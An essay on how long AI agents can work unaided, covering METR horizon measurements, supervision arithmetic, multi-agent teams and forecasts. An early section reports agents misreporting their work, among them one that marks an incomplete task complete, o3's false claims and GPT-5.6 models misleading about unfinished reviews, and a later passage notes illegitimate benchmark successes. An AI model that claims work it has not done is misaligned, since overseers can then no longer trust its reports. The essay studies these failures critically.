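People usually put more effort into the parts of a project that matter to them or prove difficult. Developers let users set how much effort a model puts in, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that the setting behaves like a fixed multiplier. At high effort, models used far more tokens even on tasks they had solved at low effort.

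Agents also manage a fixed token budget badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had 5 million tokens, and many ran out. But one using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite delivered a partial set of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

Training is the closest thing an agent has to an incentive, and it may reward agents for claiming to have done work they haven't. Reinforcement learning often gives a single score to a whole attempt. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report, it rewards both. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this does little harm on easy tasks, where doing the work takes hardly more effort than claiming to have done it. On long or tedious tasks, making the claim takes much less effort than doing the work.

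The researchers didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI has blamed similar grading for its o3 model's false claims about what it had done. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

If the explanation is right, an agent's temptation to stop early grows with the length of the task, much as people are less motivated to start work when the reward is distant. Greater intelligence may not remove this temptation. Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models were about as likely to hide an incomplete review as less capable models from the same developer. Developers would need graders that check what the agent actually did, which takes more resources as tasks get longer.

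## Managers, colleagues and institutions

An engineer who wrongly declares a payroll system finished usually finds out soon, because a colleague reads the code, a manager asks about the tax rules, or the client tries to run the payroll. Few people work for months without such feedback, so the ability to finish long projects may belong to organisations more than to the people in them.

In a note for METR, Kwa asked what it would mean for an AI to have a three-year horizon. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa concluded that there is no right answer, because METR's tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

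Kwa and colleagues had also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", or how much they share the untidy features of real work. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### How long people go unchecked

In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a consultant to a British metal-parts company, proposed measuring the level of any job by its "time-span of discretion", which is roughly how long a worker can rely on personal judgement before a manager would notice that the judgement was slightly below standard. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) gives the example of a foreman who needs a special wrench. The foreman can send a new recruit with exact instructions about the make, price and shop. Otherwise, an experienced worker has to go. Very detailed instructions for an AI agent likewise leave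 it less to decide.

Jaques also thought that people differ in the longest span they can handle. According to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), the levels range from up to three months for sales staff and line workers to five to ten years for heads of small companies, with a few people going far beyond that. If Jaques was right, even competent people have a limit on how long a task they can handle, and that limit varies widely from person to person.

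The evidence for this is modest. Spans get longer with rank, but that could mean that managers check senior staff less often. Laner and colleagues tried the method in factories around San Francisco and found that equally competent analysts could disagree about the same job, at least for wage earners' jobs. The result also depends on how the span is defined. Jaques first ended the span when a manager would notice a run of slightly poor decisions, but later ended it at the target completion date. An engineer with a year to build a payroll system has a one-year span by the later definition, even if the manager would notice poor judgement within weeks.

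### A year of payroll work, check by check

Suppose the payroll project takes 2,000 working hours. The intervals in this table are assumptions, and real teams vary a lot:

| Check | Longest gap | Share of the project | Mistakes it mostly catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | 4 hours | 0.2% | Code that breaks something else |
| Code review by a colleague | 16 hours | 0.8% | Bugs and confusing code |
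| Meeting with the manager | 40 hours | 2% | Wrong priorities, stalled work |
| Demonstration to the client | 80 hours | 4% | Misunderstood requirements |
| Review of budget and plan | 500 hours | 25% | A design or goal not worth pursuing |
| Trial with real salaries | 1,500 hours | 75% | Faults that appear only in use |

How long a mistake can go uncorrected depends on the kind of mistake. A misunderstanding of what the client wants can go uncorrected for about two weeks, a poor overall design might last three months, and a fault that appears only when the system pays real people could last nine. For most purposes the engineer has to work unaided for only a week or two at a time, but a few early decisions have to be sound enough to last much longer without correction.

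Checks help a great deal even when the worker is unreliable. Divide the year into 25 stretches of two weeks. Let p be the chance that the worker completes a stretch properly, and c the chance that a manager notices a failure and has the stretch done again. The chance that a stretch ends well is then:

p/(p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Raising this to the 25th power gives the chance of a successful year:

| Stretches the worker gets right | No checks | Manager catches 90% of failures | Manager catches 99% of failures |
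| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | practically zero | 9% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 54% | 94% |
| 90% | 7% | 76% | 97% |
| 95% | 28% | 88% | 99% |

A worker who gets half the stretches right under the stricter manager does slightly better than one who gets 90% right under the other manager. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a horizon of 80 hours when working alone would have a horizon of about 5,600 hours, or 2.8 working years, under the stricter manager. So the two readings of Kwa's question could give horizons that differ by a factor of 70.

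Supervising this agent would take a lot of work, because it would need about two attempts per stretch and the manager would have to check about 50 pieces of work in a year. Kwa also warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs probably won't halve the human labour, because the agent will fail in more complex ways. The formula also assumes that repeating two weeks' work undoes the damage, which is unlikely if the mistake was a design chosen in January.

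### Borrowed horizons

People's horizons therefore look longer than they are. In the table, an engineer who gets 95% of stretches right would finish 28% of year-long projects alone and 88% under a manager who catches nine failures in ten. Anyone who saw only the second figure would overrate what the engineer could do alone.

But institutions consist of people, and some of those people have to make decisions that nobody can judge for years. Employers also care mainly about what people achieve with ordinary support, so an agent that achieved as much with the same support would be just as useful to them. The overstatement matters most for forecasts in which agents do long projects without people.

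The same facts can support a more optimistic conclusion about AI. If an engineer needs only a modest horizon because an organisation supplies the rest, agents could have organisations too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, makes a version of this argument in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the goal, worker agents would do the pieces, and with good records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

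Cotra doubts this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs the bigger picture might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to track and document far more than human teams do, and Cotra thinks the method could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

### What falls between the pieces

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that large projects don't divide neatly into separate tasks. An engineer who finishes one part also comes away with a better understanding of the code, a new way to test it, or a slight doubt about the plan. Twenty such doubts from different parts may make the engineer rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the doubts together.

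In 2005, Newman and two friends spent about four months building the first version of what became Google Docs, roughly one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. Newman's later company, Scalyr, spent ten years building a system for analysing computer logs, with a team that grew to dozens of engineers and put in about 100 person-years. Senior engineers had to look through a month of faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new strategy and several years carrying it out. Newman thinks the skills that were enough for the first project would have been utterly inadequate for the second, and often harmful.

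This is one engineer's account of two projects, but it is evidence against Lifland's view that longer tasks mostly require the same skills again. It also shows that the organisation doesn't deserve all the credit. When customers left, no manager told Scalyr's leaders what to do, and they could make the new plan partly because of what they had learned on earlier projects.

Newman expects full automation of software engineering only when AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. Newman counted about 16 doublings from a two-hour horizon, which at seven months each would take until about the beginning of 2035. The date would be spring 2031 if the count started from the 12-hour horizon of March 2026 and used METR's 131-day doubling time. A reader of Second Thoughts who has experience in language-model research supported the guess that projects inside AI companies are short. The reader said they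 usually last three or four months, and that even the long exceptions can be divided well into smaller parts.

### Measuring tasks by team time

Adding people hardly speeds up a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work on a simple browser game divides a little better, though the game's rules and graphics keep affecting each other. On a month-long project, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock control. Cotra reports that a METR colleague named Tom has therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On METR's tasks, this team time has been close to the time one person needs, because the tasks are short. The gap between the two could grow quickly as tasks get longer.

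If agents kept improving steadily in team time, the growth of their horizons in solo time would speed up. Cotra suggests that this superexponential growth might be starting about now. Whether growth becomes superexponential depends on how team time increases with project size. In one invented case, team time beyond 20 hours grows with the square root of solo time. In another, a project with a solo time of S hours takes a large team 100S/(S + 100) hours, which is always less than 100.

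| Horizon in team time | Horizon in solo time, square root | Horizon in solo time, 100-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| 40 hours | 80 hours | 67 hours |
| 80 hours | 320 hours | 400 hours |
| 100 hours | 500 hours | unlimited |
| 160 hours | 1,280 hours | unlimited |

With the square root, solo-time horizons grow twice as fast as before but still exponentially. They become unlimited only if a large enough team could finish any project within some fixed time. Cotra's own example of a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough is a better candidate for evidence against such a limit than Scalyr's ten years, because a company that keeps changing its product isn't working on one task with a fixed end. Measuring team time would also cost far more than METR's present method, since every attempt would need a large team.

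### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 set-ups, on the same computing budget. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where several agents can look up different things at once. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently, but by 4.4 when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

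Averaged over many tasks, teams of agents do slightly worse than a single agent. *PACE* (2026) pools 358 comparisons between a team and a single agent answering once. The teams won 37% of them and trailed by about 3 percentage points on average, or 1 point if each study counts equally. But the tasks in Kim and colleagues' study are far shorter than a month's work, and longer tasks give teams an advantage that short tests can miss.

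Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain that advantage with a simple model. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context window fills up, while fresh agents risk losing information at every handover. In Anchan and Sen's example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's failure rate climbs to 19% by the hundredth step. Each handover has a 2% chance of ruining the work. If a fresh agent takes over every five steps, the chances of reaching the end without a failure are:

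| Steps | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | practically zero | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these inputs as plausible values, but they also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured single agents and handovers, and used those measurements to predict that fresh agents would do better beyond 10 steps. Fresh agents did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and their success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction.

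In the example, dividing the work raises the 50% horizon from about 23 steps to about 39. A limit remains because fresh agents only stop the failure rate from rising, and the threshold claim holds only if the rate falls. To lower the rate, the team has to find and repair its errors. Anchan and Sen cite a system that completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake by giving every move to fresh agents and having them vote on it. Each move in that puzzle depends only on the current position and a simple rule, which is rarely true of decisions in a software project.

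### Dividing up a browser and a compiler

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, has tried several ways of organising hundreds of agents on one piece of software. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that Cursor first treated the agents as equals and let them claim tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Cursor fixed the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes.

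A hierarchy worked better. Some agents planned, others completed single tasks without considering the whole project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to go on. The agents worked this way for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor also gave one agent the human job of checking quality and settling conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The agents still needed periodic fresh starts to stop them from drifting.

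Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 Claude agents and no manager to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple method. An agent claimed a task by leaving a small file that marked it as taken, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and started again with an empty context window. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, so that the agents could tell what to fix next.

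This worked well while many separate tests were failing, but not when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

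The kernel could be divided, but a person had to find out how. Anchan and Sen mention a similar case in which an expert's way of dividing a task raised GPT-5's score from 57 to 96.5, while automated methods of organising agents failed. The finished compiler had another limit, because new features and fixes frequently broke things that already worked. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code.

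### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff asked some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could exchange messages within their group, and they sent 2.7 million while solving the problem. OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents in the successful group shared the work.

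Staff also changed the agents' course along the way, so in terms of Kwa's question, the agents had a manager. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

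For the final check, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

This is strong evidence that a team of agents can shorten even the kind of task Cotra thought might be truly long. If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, in less than four days. But the 88 hours were the last stage of a longer human effort. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. By 2023 they had made a version of the frictionless equations break down, though only with a force that wasn't smooth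 enough.

A proof also suits a large team because only one attempt has to succeed. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 groups of them would have a lower chance than that. A payroll system needs every part to work, so if it has 100 parts and each has a 99% chance of working, the whole system has only a 37% chance. The payroll team also has no tool like Lean for checking whether it has understood the client, so somebody has to keep asking the client.

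## What AI agents have done on tasks of days and weeks

If the threshold claim is right, success should fall less steeply with task length as agents improve, and agents that can manage days of work should soon manage weeks. If it is wrong, developers will have to achieve each increase in task length separately, by making agents more reliable at tasks of every size.

Under METR's formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon and the usual slope of 0.86 completes 94% of one-hour tasks. A later agent with half that slope and the same success rate on one-hour tasks would have a horizon of 729 hours (27 squared), which is more than four working months. An agent with the old slope would have to fail only one in 290 one-hour tasks, instead of one in 18, to reach the same horizon.

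| Agent | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 working month | 1 working year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27-hour horizon, usual slope | 94% | 74% | 17% | 2% |
| 729-hour horizon, half the slope | 94% | 87% | 65% | 39% |
| 729-hour horizon, usual slope | 99.7% | 98% | 78% | 30% |

Flattening could therefore show up on short tasks, of which METR has many. If an agent's horizon had grown to months but it still failed one easy task in 18, that would fit the threshold claim well. Faulty tasks could produce the same pattern, though, because no agent can pass them. Kwa warns in a note for METR that errors in the tasks could hold every model's score at 98%.

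When Lifland told Filan on AXRP that the flattening did not seem to have started, METR's latest horizon was about 14 hours.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

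A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days METR measured in January for models released since 2023 and the 89 days it measured for those released since 2024. If each doubling took less time than the one before, the newest figure should be the lowest of the three. The comparison is rough because the tasks and periods differ, but it looks more like growth sped up once than that it keeps speeding up.

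The trend is easy to misread because the task suite has changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in February, and the best public model reached 27 hours nine months later. That is a doubling time of nearly eight months, slower than METR's original trend. Measured from March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, the doubling time is 4.2 months.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, so passing or failing one of them changed an agent's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. Metavert also reports that at least 16%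 of the scored successes on tasks of over eight hours were illegitimate.

Errors in task lengths could distort the trend as well as individual horizons. METR could misjudge how much growth had sped up if it consistently overestimated or underestimated the longest tasks, a point Kwa's note credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when agents reach any given horizon by about four months.

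### Difficulty at the longest lengths

Nguyen and Fithian ran the most careful test of whether longer tasks stop getting harder. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models, the latest released in May 2026. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

Apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the curve is close to the straight line METR assumes. A tenfold increase from 3 hours to 30 adds about as much difficulty as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That counts against the idea that such increases add less difficulty as tasks get longer, at least up to 30 hours, the limit of the data. Nguyen and Fithian drew a possible continuation beyond one day but labelled it hypothetical. They see no reason to assume that the line will stay straight, and think later parts could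 be unusually flat or steep.

Horizons could grow tenfold across the flat stretch with little gain in ability. If there were a similar stretch between a week and a month, horizons would jump in the same way, and forecasters could easily mistake the jump for the start of unlimited horizons. They would need tasks longer than a month to find out.

Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed, on 11 of 12 measures, METR's finding that a single shared slope predicts unseen results better than separate slopes. Horizons grew at least 240-fold between GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, and Claude Mythos, but the slope didn't change enough for separate slopes to improve the predictions. This doesn't rule out a small recent change, because METR has too few long tasks to measure one model's slope precisely.

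Even if a model's curve appears to flatten, the cause could be METR's formula. The formula describes each curve with only two numbers, so one end cannot bend independently of the other. Kwa points out that a model that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon as a result, although it is no worse at easy ones.

Repeated attempts suggest, as GPT-5's results did, that agents fail mainly because particular tasks are beyond them, and less because they make random slips. METR (2026) says in its note on modelling choices that each model typically tries each task eight times. If success depended only on a model's ability and a task's length, with chance deciding the rest, about 60% of these sets of eight would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. This is consistent with developers having to fix many separate weaknesses, though one general weakness in planning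 could also make the same tasks fail every time.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

METR wrote its tasks as tests, but OpenAI has measured agents on work that its researchers actually needed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents finished such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task, based on how long a person would take. The last two rows of the table are what METR's formula implies if tasks cluster around the middle of each band:

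| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The slope measures how the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, change with task length. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter band. In March the odds were 0.30 in the shorter band and 0.15 in the longer one, so doubling the length halved the odds. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, a drop of just over a third. The slope flattened over those seven months, as the threshold claim predicts.

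The effect is small, however. With the March slope, agents would have completed 30% of the longer tasks in October, so the only evidence for flattening is a difference of five percentage points.

A change in the mix of tasks could explain that. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the longer band contained only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 9% to 19% of the tasks would raise the success rate from 30% to 35%. Researchers may well have learned which long jobs agents do well and given them more of those. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to track the slope separately for each kind of work.

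The rates also cover only tasks of up to one working day. In a September post in the same series, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extrapolating the October figures to a three-day task gives a success rate of about 17% without help. That estimate is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern gets direction and doesn't have to succeed most of the time. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

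The 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 12 times the one implied by OpenAI's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap when he compared the companies' internal figures with METR-style horizons he had estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's.

Part of the difference comes from the success rate. OpenAI's October curve is flatter than METR's, so requiring 80% success shortens the OpenAI horizon more. At 80%, the factor of 12 becomes about 20, the same as Lifland's 2025 guess for the gap between METR-style tasks and real work. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation extrapolates from OpenAI's two bands down to tasks of about 16 minutes.

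Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The table supports this, since OpenAI's implied horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, more slowly than METR's.

### When nobody can check the answer automatically

Most of the fast growth has been in work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these areas, where answers are easy to grade. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, had not sped up in the same way, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure.

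METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results probably show a lag rather than a permanent limit.

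Long projects contain many decisions that nobody can check when they are made. An agent that can do 27 hours of checkable work may still be a poor choice for deciding what a team should spend the next month on.

### Freelance projects and two large rewrites

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

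If success on these projects depended on length as it does on METR's tasks, the time horizon would have to grow almost 50-fold for success to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow only about 11-fold in the same period. Agents therefore don't always improve more slowly on real work than on tests.

But much of this gain may have nothing to do with project length. An agent that learns to handle a new type of file can complete both short and long projects that use it. A single overall score doesn't separate such gains from a better ability to carry out long tasks. The size of a freelance job may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming task and a model's success rate, and doesn't know why.

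Agents have contributed to much larger projects when people supervised them. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support. He or she put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

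A year or two of work for a team of five is 10,000 to 20,000 hours, but that figure shouldn't be taken as the agents' horizon. If an engineer corrects an agent every few hours, the project shows only that the agent can work for a few hours between corrections, however many months the project lasts. To estimate a horizon from the rewrites, we would need to know how often the engineers stepped in and whether the agents would have recovered without them.

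Rewrites are also unusually easy to check. The old program already does what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. The agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants, and the original programmers have already made most of the big design decisions. These projects support Redwood Research's estimate that agents can do months of work when the results are easy to verify, but they are much weaker evidence of how well agents can build something new. People are more likely to write about rewrites that worked than about ones they abandoned.

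OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem raises a similar difficulty, since staff redirected the work along the way.

### Which prediction fits better

For tasks of up to about a day, the evidence moderately favours steady growth over a threshold. Tasks keep getting harder as they get longer, up to 30 hours, the same slope fits weak and strong models, and the latest doubling time isn't the shortest METR has measured. OpenAI's figures favour a threshold, but a change in the mix of tasks could explain them.

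The evidence about a threshold at several weeks or a month is much weaker, because no test of unaided agents includes enough tasks of that length. Supporters of the threshold claim can reasonably say that flattening should begin later. Suppose a forecaster starts out giving the claim a 50% probability. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of seeing clear flattening by now if the claim is true, and a 5% chance of seeing it by mistake if the claim is false. Seeing no clear flattening should then lower the forecaster's probability only to about 42%.

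A better test would need a few dozen real projects that people had been timed completing in between a week and three months, and the agents would have to work without human help. Some should have results that only an experienced person can judge. If agents did nearly as well on the three-month projects as on the week-long ones, that would be much stronger evidence for the threshold claim than anything available now.

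### What the analogy is still worth in months

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going from there to a working year takes another 3.6. The table gives the time needed for each step. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Step | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling | 3.6 months, then getting shorter |
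| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 hours to 1 working month | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1 working month to 1 working year | 25 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 1 working year to 10 working years | 23 months | 12 months | 6 months |

At the current pace, horizons on METR's tasks would reach a month in about September 2027, whereas METR's original long-run trend pointed to 2030. The difference comes from faster recent growth, since the long-run doubling time was still 196 days when METR combined its older results with newer ones in January.

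The faster horizons grow, the less the human analogy changes forecast dates. If an agent with a one-month horizon could immediately do year-long tasks, as the strongest version of the threshold claim implies, the year-long horizon would arrive 25 months early at the old pace and 13 months early at the new one. With the milder acceleration in the last column, it would arrive about four months early. An error in METR's task lengths could shift the dates by as much.

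Lifland told Filan on AXRP that progress should slow within a few years unless AI takes over much of the research, because spending on computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates. If doubling times returned to seven months once horizons reached a month, the next step would again take 25 months, and it would matter much more whether competent agents can skip it.

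The analogy also matters more for real work. If the horizon implied by OpenAI's research tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working month in about May 2029 and a working year in about November 2030. A forecaster who accepts the threshold claim at one month would expect agents to complete year-long tasks in 2029 too, about a year and a half earlier than a forecaster who rejects it.
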